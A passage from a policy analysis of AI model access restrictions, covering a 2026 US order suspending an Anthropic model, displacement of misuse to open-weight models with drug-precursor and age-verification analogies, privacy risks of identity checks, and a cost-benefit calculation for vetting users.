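The second letter, sent two weeks later, applied to the same company and one of the same models, but this time Lutnick supplied a list of organisations and included their foreign employees. Anthropic could start restoring access immediately because it knew who its business customers were and no longer had to ask about anyone's citizenship. Drafters can therefore avoid this problem by basing a rule on information that providers already record, or by giving them time to start recording it.

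Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. The order would have blocked a Canadian hospital looking for holes in its own network, but not an American who sells ransomware. A foreign spy agency could get around it with a reseller, a stolen key or an American recruit. The government can fairly reply that foreign states have more power over their own citizens, who may also be beyond the reach of American courts. That would support closer checks on people linked to particular governments, a much narrower measure than a ban on everyone who isn't American.

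The law firm Steptoe observes that under the rule, global companies might have to decide which staff may use which tools by citizenship rather than by role. A London bank with 30 security analysts, two of them American, might have to take the tool away from the other 28.

### Integrations and resellers

Many people use a model without having an account with its maker. Suppose a company in Chicago builds a scheduling program on Fable 5 and sells it to 40 firms with 50 employees each. Anthropic has one customer, but 2,000 people can send requests to the model. To obey the order, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of all 2,000, which only their employers could find out.

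National Law Review advised businesses to trace every way their systems might call the two models, including through internal tools, automated agents, and programs that switch to another model when the first is unavailable. A company whose software automatically used Anthropic's newest model might have been sending requests to Fable 5 without anyone having decided to. The law firm's article also warned that an outside supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model until the customer told it to stop.

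Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, but customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. Anthropic promised to restore cloud access as quickly as possible. Each intermediary is another company that has to carry out the rule and whose checks can fail.

A law on access should therefore specify who does the checking at each step. For example, the company in Chicago could check its 40 client firms, and each firm could check its own employees. That requires contracts and new software, which take longer to arrange than a single Friday evening.

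### What customers lost, and the Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion said it had lost its central development tool "instantaneously" and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. The company asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers under export law.

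Legion had a strong reason to describe its losses in the most serious terms, because courts rarely halt a government order over harm that money can repair. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, and Legion could still use Opus 4.8. But a small company that had rebuilt its product around Fable 5 would have had to undo that work while any competitors using other developers' models carried on.

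Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the order, and no judge ruled on these issues (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July). The November 2026 rule on computing power concerned chips, so it also left open whether using a model is an export. Lutnick or a successor could send a similar letter at any time. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he had sued partly because the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

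CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that a measure meant to prevent cyberattacks harmed the people defending against them, who had no warning or transition period. The shutdown cut vetted organisations off from Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign ones for longer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Reliability is hard to value in money, but a hospital that fears another recall may decide not to depend on an American model at all, even though this recall lasted only 18 days.

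### Notice, evidence and appeal

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions. They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same ability, and when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic. They also asked whether the company had had a chance to fix it and what it would have to do to get the order lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A company needs most of this information as soon as it receives such an order.

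According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said an "is informed" letter did not require them to. When a congressman asked how a voluntary scheme could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal". The scheme is still voluntary in law, but a developer that declines to take part has to consider that it might receive a similar order.

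Secrecy also made it hard to rule out retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. None of this proves that the order was retaliatory, and Lutnick lifted it within three weeks. If he had published his criteria and applied them to every developer, people would have had much less reason to suspect his motives.

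Advance notice would give an attacker time to use the weakness before it was closed. A legislature could instead allow an emergency order that takes effect immediately but expires after, say, ten days unless the agency gives written reasons. The agency would show the company's engineers the technical evidence within a day or two, in confidence if necessary. It would also say what repair would satisfy it, and a judge or an independent panel could review the order before any extension. According to Anthropic, the repair in this case was a single classifier. Written evidence on the first evening might have shortened the shutdown considerably.

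On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said it supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Its chief executive had called for such a power days earlier, with protection against political favouritism.

### Why an ordinary rule might work differently

Most of the disruption came from features of the order that a legislature could leave out of a law. A law could apply to every developer and give them a year to prepare, as the card industry gave shops more than a year to replace old encryption. In that time, providers could collect documents and resellers could rewrite their contracts. The shutdown is strong evidence against sudden orders that depend on unrecorded facts, but we can't use it to estimate how many customers a well-prepared provider would lose by checking their identities.

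The speed of the recovery is equally hard to generalise from. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and the dispute concerned one weakness that the company could fix. A developer without Anthropic's staff or Washington contacts might have stayed offline for months.

Nobody outside the government can say whether the order prevented any harm. If a foreign intelligence service had planned to use Fable 5 that month, the public would probably never hear of it, and the service could have used one of the other models on Anthropic's list instead.

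Anthropic also obeyed within hours because it is an American company, has an upcoming public listing, and keeps all its weights on servers it controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for Lawfare, argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should regulate it at home instead. A letter from the commerce secretary would have little effect on a relay operator abroad or anyone running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

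## Costs, privacy and use that moves elsewhere

Even when an access rule works as intended, an attacker may still get what he wants from a model the rule doesn't cover. Researchers call this displacement. Someone misusing AI usually turns to an open-weight model, which he can download and run with its refusals removed. The protection a restriction gives therefore depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

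### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, which combines many test results into one score, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The gap in scores was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months.

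AISI matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it at hacking, then counted the months between their releases. GLM 5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. In July 2026, AISI therefore put open models' lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months for GLM 5.3.

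The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI judged GLM 5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, beat GLM 5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. However, AISI's figures may slightly overstate the lag, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models.

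Suppose a provider releases a model in January that can break into a common hospital system, and lets only vetted users use that capability. If open-weight models are five months behind, attackers can download a model with the same capability in June. After that, the restriction on the January model mostly inconveniences honest users. But if the provider releases a better model in April and restricts that one too, attackers have to wait until September to match it. A rule that covers each new model can therefore keep attackers about five months behind for as long as the gap lasts. The rule should also lift the restriction on a capability once open-weight models have it.

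AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. Five months may be plenty for a browser maker that can send a repair to its users overnight. A hospital that needs nine months to replace a vulnerable scanner would still be exposed for four months. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI similarly says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can.

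Price will not stop many attackers from switching to substitutes. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker who needs only that much capability saves money by switching.

### What happened when governments restricted drug ingredients

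In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of the chemicals that illegal laboratories used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people arrested fell by 55 per cent. The effect was so large because a few distributors handled much of the supply.

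The price returned to its original level within four months, while purity, hospital admissions and drug arrests took up to 18 months to come close to theirs. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The disruption helped temporarily, but producers found other ingredients.

Many methamphetamine producers turned to cold medicines for ingredients. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy and required shops to keep them out of customers' reach. Most also required buyers to show identification, which makes these laws a close parallel to a customer check by an AI provider. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) used the laws' different starting dates to separate their effects from national trends. They estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine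 laboratories by 36 per cent and domestic production by about 25 per cent.

But the researchers found no significant change in drug arrests or in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals. The quality-adjusted price did not rise either. Users had apparently switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico increased at about that time. The laws still helped people who lived near the laboratories, which produced toxic waste.

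Under earlier federal laws, producers quickly switched to whatever remained unregulated. Congress regulated the ingredients in bulk powder in 1988 but left out tablets, and when it later tightened the rules on tablets, it exempted those sold in blister packs. An AI law that listed particular models or functions would invite the same kind of switching.

The substitute can even be better than the original. According to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*, Mexican manufacturers adopted a process with a different starting chemical, which allowed larger and purer batches. By 2010, methamphetamine made this way was most of what was available in the United States.

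### What happened when websites had to check ages

From January 2023, Louisiana and then other American states required pornography sites to verify that their visitors were adults. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) measured the response with Google search data. They used a synthetic control, which uses searches in states without such a law to estimate what would have happened if no law had passed. They registered their predictions and method in advance, so they could not pick a method afterwards to suit their conclusion.

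Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub, which obeyed them, were 51 per cent lower than the estimate. Searches for XVideos, a Czech site that ignored the laws, were 48.1 per cent higher, and those for VPNs, which hide a user's location, were 23.6 per cent higher. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same figures. Google's data do not include users' ages, so they cannot show how many of the people who left Pornhub were children.

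Searches are also only a rough guide to what people watch. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) tracked individuals' browsing instead. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the leading pornography sites.

| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Spent on sites that never restricted access | About 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites through a VPN | 30 |
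| Moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | 10 |
| No longer spent on such sites | 10 |

The laws therefore missed half of the viewing from the start. People gave up only a fifth of the other half, and most of the rest continued on the same sites. A study that counted only visits appearing to come from the affected states would have missed the VPN users and greatly exaggerated the laws' effect.

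In most of the states, Pornhub blocked everyone rather than check ages, so these studies mainly show how people respond when a service disappears. In Louisiana, Pornhub stayed and used a check that could plausibly confirm a visitor's age without revealing their identity, but searches for the site still fell sharply. A more private check may therefore not be enough to keep customers who dislike being checked at all.

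### How someone misusing AI differs

Much like a Pornhub visitor, someone who wants a convincing phishing email can go elsewhere, because many other models can write one. Checks are likely to deter mainly the least determined people. They could still be useful against novices, but the criminals who do the most damage are the most likely to keep looking.

Someone who needs an exploit for a well-defended target has fewer choices than someone looking for pornography. XVideos was about as good as Pornhub for most purposes, but it may be several months before any open-weight model can write that exploit. Access rules should therefore deter more people from the hardest tasks than the age checks did from pornography, and fewer from easy tasks.

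VPNs would also be less useful against a check that an AI provider applied in every country. A viewer in Texas can use a VPN to appear to be in a state without an age-verification law, but no location would exempt an attacker from the provider's check, so he would need a false identity, a stolen key or a relay.

In other ways, an AI misuser faces fewer obstacles than a methamphetamine producer. The producer needs new chemicals for every batch, which gives the police repeated chances to interrupt the supply, whereas an attacker has to download a model only once. The methamphetamine supply recovered after 1995 because people worked to get round the shortage, but AI attackers can wait for open-weight models, which companies release for reasons unrelated to access rules. A government that restricts only closed models has little influence over how long they must wait.

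### The cost to small providers

If a law required someone to be available at all times to review urgent alerts, even a small provider would have to cover 168 hours a week. That takes at least five full-time employees, allowing for holidays and illness. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $750,000 a year. This is almost 2 per cent of the $40 million revenue of Wren's maker, the hypothetical small developer, but less than 0.004 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. Outside testing, legal advice and secure storage would widen the difference, so such rules tend to entrench large companies.

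A small provider could save money by buying monitoring from the cloud company that hosts its model, which already has staff on duty at night and could spread their cost over many clients. But the cloud company would then see what the provider's customers were doing, and it may sell a competing model.

### Delays for researchers and defenders

Suppose a graduate student in Nairobi finds a flaw in software that hospitals use. The software's maker doubts that the flaw is serious, so she wants a model to write a harmless demonstration of it. She is hard to vet because she doesn't work for a security company or have a contract with a client. If approval takes three weeks, she loses about a sixth of a four-month lead over attackers, or a tenth of a seven-month lead. If the provider doesn't offer the restricted functions in Kenya, or a government bars foreigners, as the United States did in June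 2026, she can't apply.

A defender waiting for approval can use an open-weight model instead, as Hugging Face did during the break-in by OpenAI's agents. But she would then have roughly the same tools as the attackers, so slow approval takes away some of the advantage that the restriction was meant to give defenders.

Biology provides some evidence of how security rules affect research. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its controls on laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, known as select agents, and on the people who work in them. In 2010 Dias and colleagues compared the number of research papers per million dollars of funding before and after the new laws. The first two columns below show their results, as reported in *Pathogen Security*. The last column shows what each figure would have been after the new laws if it had fallen by the same proportion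 as the figure for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover.

| Papers per $1 million | Before 2002 | After 2002 | With the same fall as *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 11 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 17 |

The comparison suggests that anthrax research became much more expensive and Ebola research somewhat more expensive, but it does not show that the rules caused all of the increase. *Pathogen Security* notes that Dias and her colleagues did not account for the kind of research each laboratory was doing. Funding also rose quickly after 2001, and money spent on a new building produces no papers until scientists move in.

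Scientists also published more papers on Ebola and anthrax each year, and more people took part in the research. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but fell for anthrax research that did not require live, dangerous bacteria, even though that work posed much less risk. This may mean that caution spread beyond the work the rules were meant to control.

The most likely explanation is that strict security made research more expensive and that a lot of public money kept it going. An AI access law might impose similar costs without providing any such funding. If a legislature wants independent researchers to keep testing models, it may have to pay for their vetting and secure equipment.

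### Identity documents that leak

In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had breached a company handling some of its customer support. Discord said the attackers might have obtained photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age.

Victims of such a leak can change their passwords, but not their faces or dates of birth. A criminal can use a photo of someone's passport to open accounts in that person's name, perhaps including one with an AI provider. Each provider that collects identity documents therefore makes it a little easier for criminals to deceive other providers.

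A leak from an AI provider could be worse than Discord's if it also linked people's identity documents to their questions. Someone who had asked about bankruptcy or an abortion could face blackmail. A restricted tier would have far fewer records, but they would be attractive to spies because they would show who has access to the strongest hacking tools and where those people work.

A law can require providers to delete documents soon after checking them and keep only a note of the result. This limits how much a thief can take at once. But a provider that deletes every document cannot later re-examine a suspicious approval or show an inspector what it checked, so the law would have to allow some exceptions for the restricted tier.

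### Losing the choice to be anonymous

A woman planning to leave a violent husband may want advice before anyone knows about her plans. If a chatbot requires her name and a photograph of her passport, she may decide not to ask. Access rules are not meant to stop users like her, but if she never asks, no count of wrongful refusals will include her.

The broadest current American proposal, the GUARD Act, would affect people like her, although its purpose is to protect children. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. Their original text would require every chatbot user to open an account and prove their age with a government ID or another reliable method, not just by typing in a date of birth. The text would also ban companion chatbots for minors.

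The bill covers chatbots in general, however weak the model behind them. An adult who sells ransomware would pass its age check, so the check would do little against the threats that justify checks on high-capability models. A legislature could easily mistake a universal age check for a security measure, or reuse the age records to track adults.

Age checks for sexual material are already common. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 American states with active age-verification laws as of January 2026. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law by six votes to three under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. States may keep sexual material from children, but chatbots also answer questions about history, medicine and politics, so a court could find that checking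 all their users restricts far more lawful speech than the Texas law does.

When use moves elsewhere, lawmakers may also add further restrictions. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that lawmakers who see people evading age checks may be tempted to ban VPNs or block Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. Some jurisdictions are already discussing a VPN ban, although many companies need VPNs to connect their employees to the office. In AI, the same reasoning could lead lawmakers who require checks on closed models to ban downloads of open ones. A legislature should weigh the harm such a ban would do, including to private use and independent research, rather than adopt it just to make an earlier rule work.

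### Remedies and their limits

The simplest way to protect privacy is to require ID only from people who want restricted functions. A woman planning to leave her husband, for example, could then use the ordinary service without giving her name. The provider's logs of ordinary use may still identify people who never showed ID.

A provider could ask those who do apply to prove one fact instead of their full identity. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* compares uploading an ID, estimating age from a face, and using a verifiable digital credential. A face cannot show whether someone is a security professional, so the credential is the most promising of these for AI.

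Suppose a professional body checks that Marta, the security consultant, is qualified, and puts a signed statement confirming this on her phone. When she applies for the hacking functions, her phone proves to the provider that it holds a valid statement from that body, without revealing her name. The phone can also create a number for Marta that is always the same at this provider but different everywhere else. If she misuses the model, the provider can ban that number so that she cannot return with a new account.

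This arrangement has several weaknesses. The provider has to trust the professional body, and attackers will look for the most careless body. Marta could lend her phone to someone else. Two providers could ban the same person without knowing it, because they would see different numbers. The police could find out who had written an attack only if the professional body kept a record linking numbers to names, and somebody could steal that record. The method therefore suits large groups of users who each pose little risk better than it suits the few hundred people with the most dangerous access.

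Appeals can correct mistakes if a person with the authority to change the result reviews them by a fixed date. But appellants often have to send more documents than they did at first, and the Discord breach shows that such documents can be exposed. A provider could let people show their documents on a live video call without keeping a copy, but that is slower and more expensive, and a convincing fake video might deceive the reviewer.

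### When the benefit covers the cost

A simple calculation shows how displacement relates to the burden on honest users. All its figures are invented except the range for the lead, which comes from AISI.

A provider has 1,000,000 honest customers and 100 attackers. Its strongest functions let each attacker do $20,000 more damage a month than he could with the open-weight models available when the provider releases its model. The provider then introduces an identity check for everyone. In the following year:

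- 10 per cent of the attackers give up, which prevents 12 months of damage each.
- 60 per cent switch to open-weight models, which take five months to catch up, so the check prevents five months of damage each.
- 30 per cent pass the check or use a relay, and carry on as before.

On average, the check prevents 0.10 × 12 + 0.60 × 5 = 4.2 months of damage per attacker. For 100 attackers, that is worth $8.4 million, or $8.40 per honest customer. The check is worthwhile if it costs the average honest customer less than $8.40 a year in fees, time, lost work and privacy.

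The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the new break-even cost.

| Assumption | Low value | Break-even cost | High value | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attackers who give up | 5% | $7.20 | 20% | $10.80 |
| Share who switch to open models | 40% | $6.40 | 80% | $10.40 |
| Months of lead | 4 | $7.20 | 7 | $10.80 |

The break-even cost is $4.40 with all three assumptions at their low values and $16 with all three at their high values. The cost per honest user can vary much more than that, so it is the input that decides whether a check is worthwhile. An automated check that takes a minute might cost $1, while a check that takes an hour of a professional's time might cost $50. The $1 check is worthwhile under every combination in the table, and the $50 check under none.

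The lead over open-weight models would change the conclusion only if it fell to zero. If open-weight models could do the same damage on the first day, the break-even cost would fall from $8.40 to $2.40, because the check's only benefit would come from attackers who gave up. The calculation also assumes that damage after the five-month lead is unavoidable, so the check would be worth more if defenders repaired the weaknesses in that time.

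The provider could instead check only people who apply for its restricted functions. If 4,950 of them are honest and 50 are malicious, the break-even cost under the original assumptions rises to about $848 per honest applicant, because far fewer honest people are checked. With all three assumptions at their low values, it is still about $444. A $300 check that involved telephoning an applicant's employer and reading a contract would therefore be worthwhile in either case.

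These results also depend on how much damage each attacker does, which nobody has measured well. If each attacker did $2,000 of damage a month instead of $20,000, the break-even cost for the small group would be about $85, and the $300 check would no longer be justified.

The uncertainty is much greater in biology. If an attacker had a one-in-a-million chance each month of causing an epidemic that cost $1 trillion, the expected damage would be $1 million a month, and the break-even cost of checking everyone would be $420 per honest customer. If the chance were one in a billion, the break-even cost would be 42 cents. No one can estimate such a small probability accurately enough to choose between those figures, so the calculation is more useful for ordinary cybercrime, where insurers and the police have records of past losses.
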